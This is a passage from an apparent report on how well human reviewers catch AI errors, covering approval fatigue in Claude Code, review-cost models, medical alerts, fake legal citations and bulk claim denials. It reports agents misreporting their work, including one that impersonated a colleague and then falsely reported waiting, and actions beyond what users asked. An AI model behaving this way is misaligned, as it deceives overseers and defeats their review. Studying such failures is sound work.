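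Reviewers may also respond to how often each kind of error occurs, not only to the overall error rate. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Rarity explains less of this gap if the rarest items were also harder to recognise. Still, a reviewer who often corrects an AI's wording may be poor at catching a wrong dose that appears once in a thousand cases.

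According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missing rare targets, including having two people search together and forcing people to respond more slowly. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. Seeded errors, which an organisation can use to measure the catch rate, might help similarly by making errors less rare.

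### What happens when the AI improves

A more accurate AI makes errors rarer, which can cause the same reviewers to catch a smaller share of them. In the worked example, a better model made 100 errors a month instead of 500, and reviewers still caught 80%, so 20 escaped. If the catch rate fell to 60%, 40 would escape, twice as many as the operator expected.

This is still better than the 100 that escaped under the old model. Reviewers would have to miss every one of the new model's errors for as many to escape. Similarly, in the 2005 experiment, targets became 50 times rarer and missed targets fell about twelvefold, from 3.5% of all trials to 0.3%. The main danger is therefore that the operator will overestimate how much protection review adds, and perhaps loosen other safeguards as a result.

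A stricter criterion also reduces false corrections. Suppose that as the catch rate falls to 60%, the false correction rate falls from 1% to 0.5%. Reviewers then let 40 errors through and spoil about 50 correct outputs, for a total of 90 wrong results, compared with 119 at the old rates. The less vigilant reviewers do better if all wrong results are equally bad, but much worse if a missed error can destroy a database and a false correction causes a minute's delay.

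### One dangerous command among routine ones

Claude Code is a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic that can run commands on a user's computer. In manual mode, it asks permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts and that repeated approvals led to approval fatigue. The company built an alternative, auto mode, in which a classifier (another AI model) checks proposed actions and blocks those that look dangerous.

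Before making auto mode the default for many users, Anthropic compared it with manual approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

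The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number that only one of the two caught, from which the rest of this table follows:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

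Adding the testers' decisions to the classifier's would have raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught about 5% of the commands the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, apparently because the commands that were hard for the classifier were also hard for people.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

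The fall from 17% to 5% also has more than one possible cause. By the fiftieth prompt, a tester had worked for longer, answered more requests and seen a longer run of harmless commands, and each of these could have caused the decline. The testers in the two groups may also have differed. Anthropic does not explain how it chose when to show the dangerous prompt, and testers who approve everything quickly may be more likely to reach 50 prompts.

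The testers worked in a test environment and had little to lose from a destructive command, so developers protecting their own projects might catch more. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous. Subtler ones might be harder to catch. The experiment gives no false correction rate because it reports only the testers' responses to dangerous commands.

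Anthropic was evaluating its own product and had a commercial reason to prefer this result. Its earlier tests were less favorable to the classifier, which missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic wrote then that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checked every action, and in August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these problems to explain easily, but the 13.6% is not an estimate of the catch rate among working developers.

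### What users do outside the experiment

By August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex. They may, but the approval rate can't establish it, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% if only 3% of prompts deserved rejection.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to object when they have something to consider. Plans come up less often than permission prompts and set the direction of a whole task. They also give users more to disagree with, so some of the difference in rejection rates would remain even if people read every prompt carefully.

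Users who switch the prompts off are better evidence of fatigue. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether. A catch rate measured only on answered prompts would exclude all of these cases.

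Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how harmful each session's actions were and whether the user had asked for them. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This supports the experiment's result, but users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier tasks. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions.

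### A reviewer who is right to stop checking

Some inattention may be sensible. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer who wants to minimise the total time a task takes, including the time somebody later spends dealing with an error the reviewer missed. The model builds on wartime research into searching for hidden objects.

Suppose an AI draft contains an error with probability q. If there is one, the reviewer takes κ minutes on average to find it, and the chance of finding it within V minutes is

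1 − e^(−V/κ)

so the first minutes of checking are the most productive. An error that the reviewer finds takes R minutes to repair, and one that escapes costs c minutes later. Each find therefore saves c − R minutes. At the start, the reviewer's chance of finding an error is about q/κ per minute, so checking is worthwhile only if q(c − R)/κ is greater than 1. This gives a threshold for the AI error rate:

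threshold = κ/(c − R)

In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and an escaped error carries a penalty of 600. The threshold error rate is 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%. When the AI is wrong less often than that, the best policy is not to check at all.

Above the threshold, the reviewer should check until the next minute is no longer worth its cost. That point comes when the chance of an undiscovered error has fallen to 0.85%, however high it was at the start. The best checking time is κ ln(q/threshold), and the share of drafts with an escaped error stays constant. Lijo's formulas give these values:

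| AI error rate | Best checking time | Catch rate | Drafts with an escaped error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% |

The catch rate falls sharply as the AI improves, even though this reviewer never gets tired or bored. Improving the AI from a 10% to a 1% error rate saves 11.5 minutes of checking per draft and does not reduce the number of errors that escape. But if clearer evidence halved the average time needed to find an error, the threshold would halve to 0.42%, and the rate of escaped errors would also halve when the AI's error rate is above the threshold.

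This depends on the reviewer knowing the AI's error rate. Suppose the true rate is 10% but the reviewer believes it is 1%. The reviewer checks for less than a minute, and 8.5% of drafts go out with an error. The reviewer appears to save about 12 minutes per draft, but Lijo calculates that the total time rises by 33.5 minutes once somebody has dealt with the extra errors. Underestimating the AI adds less time, about 7 minutes per draft when the reviewer believes the error rate is ten times the true rate.

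The reviewer must also care about all the time lost to an escaped error, which is often someone else's time. If a reviewer in this example counted only 60 of the 600 minutes, the threshold would be 5/50, or 10%, and the reviewer would stop checking any AI with an error rate below that.

The rate of escaped errors stays constant because of the model's assumptions, which include at most one important error per draft and a search that is never quite exhaustive. Under other assumptions about how people search, it changes with the AI's error rate. For instance, if the reviewer stops at the first error found, the rate of escaped errors is 0.84% when the AI's error rate is 2% and 0.60% when the AI's error rate is 30%.

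Lijo tested parts of the model on AI reviewers, not on people. A Claude model checked short financial briefs against company filings and could look up one line at a time. Its instructions set the time lost at 3 minutes per lookup and 10 hours per escaped error, so checking all nine lines was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong. The reviewer checked more when the stated error rate was higher, but it almost always checked either every line or none. At a stated rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three quarters of reviews. At stated rates of 10% or more, it checked every line and no errors escaped. The experiment therefore did not reproduce the constant rate of escaped errors.

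It did show the harm of misplaced trust. When the AI reviewer was told the error rate was 3% but it was really 30%, the reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of briefs went out with a wrong figure. When it was told the true rate, no brief did. The reviewer corrected the wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so all the errors it missed came from not looking, as most of the students' errors in the flight task probably did. But a model that follows the costs in its instructions is weak evidence of how a person would review at the end of a shift.

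### Telling economy from fatigue

Review records may not show whether a reviewer is checking less because of fatigue or because errors seem rare. Someone who starts a shift expecting one output in 20 to be wrong and then sees 100 good ones can reasonably lower that estimate and check less. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 vigilance studies that attributes much of the decline in detection during a watch to this kind of learning. People begin by overestimating how often signals occur, and report fewer as they learn that signals are rare.

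Mackworth found that breaks restored performance. Rest relieves tiredness, but people don't forget in half an hour how rare errors are. This suggests that learning to expect few errors is not the only reason attention falls.

Someone who is saving effort should also answer quickly. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff found that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that many of their misses are hasty responses which they correct if they have the chance. They seem to save slightly too much effort, and letting reviewers undo an approval for a short time might help them catch some of those errors.

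Other misses come from mind wandering. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 trials. The T was present in 10% of trials for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the trials, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. People whose minds had wandered missed more targets and took longer to decide correctly that no target was there. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect.

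This is evidence against the idea that people were only economizing, since they gained nothing from being slower and less accurate. But it relies on people's own reports of what they were thinking, and some of the statistical models that Dewis and colleagues compared fitted almost equally well. They conclude that rarity probably also has a direct effect.

The published Claude Code results can't show whether testers missed dangerous commands because they were tired or because they chose not to look, since the results include no breaks, reading times or variation in stakes. A paid tester loses nothing if a test environment is destroyed, so Lijo's model would predict very little checking even at the first prompt. A better experiment would randomly assign the position of the dangerous command, give half of the testers a break just before it, tell some of them how often such commands occur, and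 pay some of them for each one they catch. A higher catch rate after a break would mean that tiredness was at least part of the cause, while a higher rate with payment would mean that testers had been choosing not to look.

### Alerts that are usually wrong

False alarms in hospitals are a problem because staff stop reading them. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations, and doctors can change the order or override the alert. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) gives override rates for drug-interaction alerts of 49% to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%. It also cites Ancker and colleagues, who found that doctors paid less attention to each alert when a patient encounter produced more of them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that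 overriding can become a habit, leading doctors to dismiss even the alerts that could prevent harm.

Reviewers can have a high override rate even when they are paying attention. At one large medical centre, doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review classed 92% of them as clinically insignificant. A doctor who judged every alert correctly would have overridden about 44 of the 48. A doctor who dismissed 92% of them at random would have had the same override rate but missed nearly all of the four that mattered. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with more selective criteria, which cut the number of alerts by 75% and made doctors more willing to accept it.

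Override rates also depend on how each hospital sets up its infusion pumps' safety software. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (2026) found very different override rates among hospitals that used this software to a similar extent.

Doctors override fewer alerts when the alerts concern something specific about the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers warnings for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain common painkillers. Doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. The rate was 60% for patients who had taken this type of painkiller before and 4% for the others, which suggests that doctors were weighing the patient's history. The overall rate stayed between 34% and 40% each year from 2020 to 2024, with no sign that doctors were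 gradually learning to ignore the alerts.

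## What the review screen shows and what it hides

A warning about a patient's own genes gives a doctor something specific to weigh, but many review screens offer much less. Even a rested and sceptical reviewer will then miss errors, because no evidence against the AI's output is readily available. The screen may show a score without reasons, or a summary that the AI wrote about its own work. The output may contain errors that leave no visible sign. Checking may also take many clicks when approving takes only one.

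### A score without reasons

In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities began using a "risk classification model" on applications for childcare benefits. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model worked, drawing on an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority. The model checked each application against several dozen risk factors, gave points for those that applied and added them up. Applications that resembled earlier inaccurate ones scored higher. The tax authorities approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official, who reviewed them by hand and could label the applicant a fraudster. Selection by the model was enough to suspend a family's payments.

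The official received no information about why a score was high. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, so a family might be under review partly because of its nationality, and the official had no way to see that. Parents who asked which information was false or missing often got no answer.

Officials could read the application but did not know why the model had flagged it, so they could only search for any fault they could find. Under the rules, even a minor fault, such as a missing signature on the childcare contract, was enough for the authorities to reclaim all the benefits a family had received. An official could therefore find a reason to act against a family without testing whether the flag was justified.

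The authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud, and the Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Amnesty does not attribute all of the harm to the model, because harsh rules and ignored warnings also caused much of it. Its report also doesn't give the number of wrongly flagged families whom officials cleared, so we can't calculate a catch rate from this case.

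Showing the reasons for a score might not have been enough either. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, officials investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Officials willing to do that might not have objected to a score that counted citizenship. But visible reasons would have given courts and auditors something to challenge.

### A summary written by the system under review

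An agent's report on its own work describes what the agent believes it did. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a log from a simulated software company in which an AI agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent, logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. A manager who read only those reports would have concluded that a colleague was slow to answer, and would have had to look at the agent's actions to find the real problem.

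The study also examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 68 of them, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68, the agents either never mentioned the evidence or acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify results noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the results as verified. A summary by such an agent would probably leave out the evidence a reviewer needs. Claude labelled the runs. In 88 of them, the researchers compared the step where Claude thought the error began with the step that human annotators had marked as the decisive mistake. The two were within one step in 59% of those runs. The researchers have no such comparison for Claude's labels on ignored evidence.

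Even the final answer may not come from the agents. In 25 of 58 runs in one collection, a content filter crashed the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The researchers found these crashes with a text search, so this result does not depend on Claude's judgement. A reviewer who saw only the answer could not have known about the crash.

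Giving reviewers the full log would make the evidence available only in principle. The researchers excluded logs of more than 200,000 characters because no human or model reads that much in one pass.

### Citations to cases that do not exist

An invented legal citation has the same parts as a real one, including the parties' names, a year and a number. On 21 April 2026, a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes crimes in England and Wales, decided to continue a case against a child. Her written record cited a nonexistent 2024 judgment, *R v J*, three times. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026). The child's lawyers discovered the false citation after the CPS sent them the record in October.

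The prosecutor then explained that she had meant a different judgment, from 2009. Rose (2026) reports in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* that the judges called her explanation unsatisfactory but decided the error did not affect the outcome. The court did not explain how the citation got into the record, but the Guardian understands that it came from an AI-generated answer to an internet search. The Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес reports in *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026) that the CPS's rules already required a person to check AI outputs.

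Two senior lawyers approved the decision, and the invented case went undetected for more than five months. A search of a law database would have exposed it. The opposing lawyers, who had a strong reason to test the argument, finally noticed it.

Damien Charlotin, a French legal scholar, keeps a database of court decisions about filings containing AI-invented material. It held 712 cases at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 on 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Charlotin logged 462 new cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the fall largely to better AI models.

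The database includes only errors that somebody caught and a court wrote about. It doesn't show how many invented citations went unnoticed, or how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and checked properly, so it can't be used to calculate a catch rate. A fall in the count could mean that there are fewer errors or that the remaining ones are harder to spot.

Charlotin lists a November 2025 immigration case in a UK tribunal in which the lawyer cited one invented case and misrepresented four real ones. Checking that each case exists would have exposed only the invented one. To find the other four errors, a reviewer would have had to read the judgments. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but left the false statements of law in the brief, which made the error harder to see.

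Consultants' reports have the same weakness. In 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations accepted and published a Deloitte report about the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, then noticed that it cited a book he had never heard of, attributed to a law professor he knew of, on a subject outside her field. The book did not exist, and the report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of a language model, and refunded part of its fee. Checking a library catalogue and the published judgment would have revealed both fabrications. Rudge was suspicious before he looked anything up because he knew the field, which many people who sign off such reports do not.

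### Confident reviewers and silent defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people notice errors of this kind in code. They had 36 people with at least basic Python skills each use a coding agent to complete six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an obvious defect that made the supplied tests fail in two, and had a silent defect that broke a requirement but still passed the tests in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

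Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, or 39%. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident about defective code as about code they had fixed, so organisations will learn little about which approvals are likely to be wrong by asking reviewers how sure they are. Time spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes per task when participants caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went into fixing it.

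In one task, the code had to keep a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The researchers traced how far participants got towards evidence of this kind:

| Stage reached | Silent-defect tasks |
|---|---|
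| All tasks with a recorded result | 71 |
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, so they recognised 32 of the 71 defects, a catch rate of 45%. They failed to repair four of those 32. Only nine of the 43 failures happened after the participant had produced evidence of the defect. In the other 34, the participant had often done some checking, but none of it could have exposed the error.

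After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. The share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checks about as often as before, but aimed them better. Practice may explain some of the improvement. An obvious failure may also have briefly made people more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, though the second figure comes from six people.

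Nothing depended on the tasks, which were short, and one participant said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. Success rates also ranged from 8% to 75% between tasks, so a different choice of defects could easily have made the overall result much higher or lower.

### One click to approve, many to check

In the coding study, participants could easily run the supplied tests, but to write a useful new one they had to reread the requirements, think of a case the supplied tests had missed and work out the right answer. Many did something easier, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. Similarly, a user can approve a command at a Claude Code permission prompt much faster than they can work out what it will do.

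Similarly, a lawyer signs a legal brief once but has to open every cited case to check it. Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that invented citations keep appearing despite court orders, ethics opinions and training. One group's lawyers must have known the danger after being caught citing fake cases, but Masnick, of the technology blog Techdirt, reports that they then filed a corrected brief with more fake cases in it.

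Lijo's model of a time-saving reviewer gives a rough estimate of how many more errors escape when the screen slows the reviewer down. Suppose the evidence is scattered over several systems, so finding an error takes 20 minutes on average instead of the 5 in the earlier example. The threshold for checking then rises from 0.85% to about 3.4%. If the AI's error rate is above that, four times as many errors escape as before, with no change in the reviewer's diligence or the AI's accuracy.

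Bringing the evidence closer to the reviewer directly reduces the time needed to find an error. Making approval slower, for example with a second confirmation, would achieve nothing in this model because it leaves that time unchanged.

### When an explanation helps

An explanation from the AI seems an obvious way to put evidence in front of the reviewer. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output, with its mistakes left in, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

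| Format | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Followed the AI when its diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | +5.0 points (could be chance) | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points (could be chance) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

The last column gives little support for Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that seeing the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the AI's errors. Radiologists followed wrong advice about 30% of the time whether or not they saw the reasoning, so their catch rate was about 70%. The higher accuracy may have other causes. GPT-4 was right in one more case out of 20 when it reasoned step by step, and the radiologists may have accepted more of its correct diagnoses. In terms of the basic formula, the reasoning may have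 lowered the AI error rate and the false correction rate without raising the catch rate.

Further analyses gave mixed results. Reasoning kept its advantage after adjusting for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. It had no significant advantage when the analysis included only cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, but this restriction also removed many cases where the format could have mattered.

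The ranked list did worst, although doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Perhaps a list looks as if somebody has already considered the alternatives. But GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, and not always the same ones. The cases it got wrong with the list may have been harder, so the 80% is uncertain.

Radiologists followed the advice about as often when the explanation was wrong as when it was correct, which suggests that many of them did not check it closely. An explanation is most likely to help reviewers catch errors when it makes a claim they can check against something the AI did not write. For instance, if the explanation mentions a mass in the left kidney, the radiologist can look for it on the scan. An explanation without such a claim may only make the answer more persuasive.

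To learn whether an explanation helps reviewers find errors or only makes them agree more often, an organisation has to measure how often they agree with right outputs and with wrong outputs separately. If the explanation raises both rates equally, it has only made reviewers more likely to agree.

### Source links

A link beside each claim lets a reviewer open the evidence directly, if the evidence is there. The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don’t Check Out* (2026) summarises an audit of 1,826 citations given by the AI search engine Perplexity for facts about technology companies. In 34.7% of cases, the page would not open or contained none of the figures Perplexity cited it for. A claim with a bad link may still be true, but the reviewer has to look for other evidence to check it. A second audit traced many of Perplexity's product recommendations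 to a network of 215,128 machine-made pages. A link to one of those pages may open and match the claim but still be worthless as evidence.

Legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering have similar trouble. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which such tools gave false information at rates of 17% to 33%. It also mentions a new US court rule requiring verification that the authorities cited in filings exist and are cited accurately. Software can do much of the work of checking that an authority exists, and Charlotin has built a reference checker for this. Checking that it is cited accurately still requires someone to compare the claim with the text. A link that opens the exact passage would shorten that job, but the audits tested link quality and did not measure whether links help people catch errors.

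### Tests and diffs

Participants in the coding study readily noticed defects that automated tests exposed, but some took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, even though the researchers had warned them not to. One participant noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether capital letters mattered, tried it, and found the defect. Dissanayake and colleagues propose that software should help with this by stating what the passing tests establish and pointing out which requirements no test covers. They have not yet tested the idea.

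A diff shows exactly what a change adds and removes, so the reviewer doesn't have to read the whole file. Unlike a summary, it doesn't rely on the AI to report its changes correctly. For the agent that renamed its account, one line with the old and new names would have exposed the mistake. Diffs help less with omissions. A diff of the billing code would show everything the agent wrote, but the reviewer would still have to remember that the code should handle refunds. The coding study did not compare screens with and without diffs, so it gives no estimate of how much they raise the catch rate.

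### Independent evidence

For each of the 95 failed runs, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also estimated which controls would have reached the error. A separate AI judge that read the evidence the agents had ignored would have reached 74% of the failures. Comparing the agents' beliefs with the actual state of files and websites would have reached 43%, source records showing where each fact came from 38%, human review 33% and tests 21%. Source records were the most direct remedy more often than any other control, mainly because they would have blocked invented facts. These estimates are Claude's judgements from reading the logs, and nobody has rerun the agents with the controls in place.

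A second check adds little if it uses only the information available to the first. The study cites earlier work in which a verifier with the same information as the worker was of little use, and a person who reads only the AI's account is likely to be of little use too. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County were better placed because they could open the original records.

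## When there is more output than reviewers can check

Opening the original records takes time, and an AI can produce work faster than an organisation can hire people to check it. The time that review needs is easy to estimate:

reviewer hours = outputs × share reviewed × minutes per review / 60

The service in the worked example produces 10,000 outputs a month. Reviewing all of them at 3 minutes each takes 500 hours. Five reviewers with 125 hours a month each for reviewing have 625 hours in total, so they are busy 80% of that time. The 3-minute estimate should come from watching careful reviews, including the time to open the evidence, because an average from the system's logs may come from reviewers who are already hurrying.

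### Why queues grow before reviewers run out of time

Without the spare 20%, outputs would wait much longer. Under Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, the average number of items in a steady system equals the average arrival rate multiplied by the average time each item spends there. If 16 outputs arrive per hour and each takes a quarter of an hour from arrival to decision, four are in the system on average.

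The law doesn't give the wait itself, which depends on how busy the reviewer is. In the simplest standard model of a queue, outputs arrive at random and review times vary widely around their average. The average time from arrival to decision is then

m/(1 − u)

where m is the average review time and u is the share of the reviewer's time in use. A single reviewer who needs 3 minutes per output can handle at most 20 an hour:

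| Outputs arriving per hour | Reviewer's time in use | Average time to a decision | Average number in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes | 1 |
| 16 | 80% | 15 minutes | 4 |
| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes | 9 |
| 19 | 95% | 1 hour | 19 |
| 19.8 | 99% | 5 hours | 99 |

Increasing the load from 16 to 19 outputs an hour adds 19% to the work but quadruples the wait. A reviewer can't save idle minutes from a quiet spell for the next burst of work. When the reviewer has almost no spare time, outputs from one burst are still in the queue when the next arrives. A team that shares one queue has shorter waits because somebody is more likely to be free, but its waits also rise steeply as the team nears full capacity.

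### Twice the output with the same staff

Suppose the service's volume doubles to 20,000 outputs a month. Reviewers would need 1,000 hours and still have 625.

If reviewers keep spending 3 minutes on each output, they finish 12,500 a month and the backlog grows by 7,500 a month. After three months, 22,500 outputs are waiting, and the newest will wait 1.8 months for a decision. The outputs that do go out are as good as before.

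Reviewers can instead check every output by spending 1.9 minutes on each, but they will catch fewer errors. Lijo's search formula, in which the first minutes of checking find the most errors, gives a rough estimate of the difference. If reviewers catch 80% of errors in 3 minutes, they catch about 63% in 1.9 minutes.

The operator could also release 7,500 outputs a month without review. If it picks them at random, about 375 of them are wrong.

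The table keeps the AI error rate at 5% and the false correction rate at 1%. The error budget is still 2% of results.

| | Before doubling | Backlog | Less time per item | Unreviewed release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results released per month | 10,000 | 12,500 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Wrong results | 195 | 244 | 556 | 619 |
| Share wrong | 1.95% | 1.95% | 2.8% | 3.1% |

Hurrying every review does slightly better here than skipping some, but only because of the search formula. If reviewers needed two minutes just to open the right records, a 1.9-minute review would find almost nothing, and checking fewer outputs properly would be better. Only letting a backlog build keeps the service within its budget, but few customers will accept a wait that gets longer every month.

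### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

The American health insurer Cigna had doctors approve automated claim denials with almost no time for each one. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, describes the process, called PXDX (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis").

Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses to pay on medical grounds. Former Cigna executives said that each denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so the company had paid for many cheap tests. To change this, a team at Cigna listed the tests and procedures it would accept for particular illnesses, and software flagged claims that did not match the list. Former employees said that doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, with one saying that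 it took 10 seconds to sign 50.

Company documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Reviewing every claim for 3 minutes would have taken 15,000 hours. In 100 hours, the doctors could have reviewed only 2,000 claims at that pace, less than 1% of the total, and would have had to sign the rest unseen.

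One of the denials was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency. Van Terheyden then went to an independent reviewer, who found the test justified, and Cigna paid. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial, so successful appeals would reveal few of the wrong denials. Nobody has published the share of denials that were wrong, and many may have been correct under the patients' insurance plans. The software was much simpler than a modern AI model, but the doctors had the same task as anyone who approves an AI's outputs in bulk.

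Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that the process speeds up payment for routine screenings with the correct diagnosis codes, and that the review happens after treatment and so never prevents care. The company calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions. It says that its doctors reviewed the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim before approving a denial. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to decide whether some services were medically necessary.

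Even by Cigna's account, the doctors had little besides the information the software had already compared. They could have caught a coding mistake or a misapplied policy, but they would have needed the patient's file to find a medical reason that the claim form left out.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits but let claims of breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition go ahead. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), the judge let them proceed because Cigna itself required a human doctor to evaluate the need for care. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), three of the six plaintiffs could not bring the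 surviving claims because Cigna had presented evidence that PxDx did not handle their cases and they had offered no evidence that it did.

The court has not decided whether the reviews were adequate. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, the two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask to represent a wider class of patients, and one of 11 January 2027 for Cigna to respond. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar lawsuit over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

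### A company that doubled its code changes

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year using AI. The measure was the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that have been accepted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

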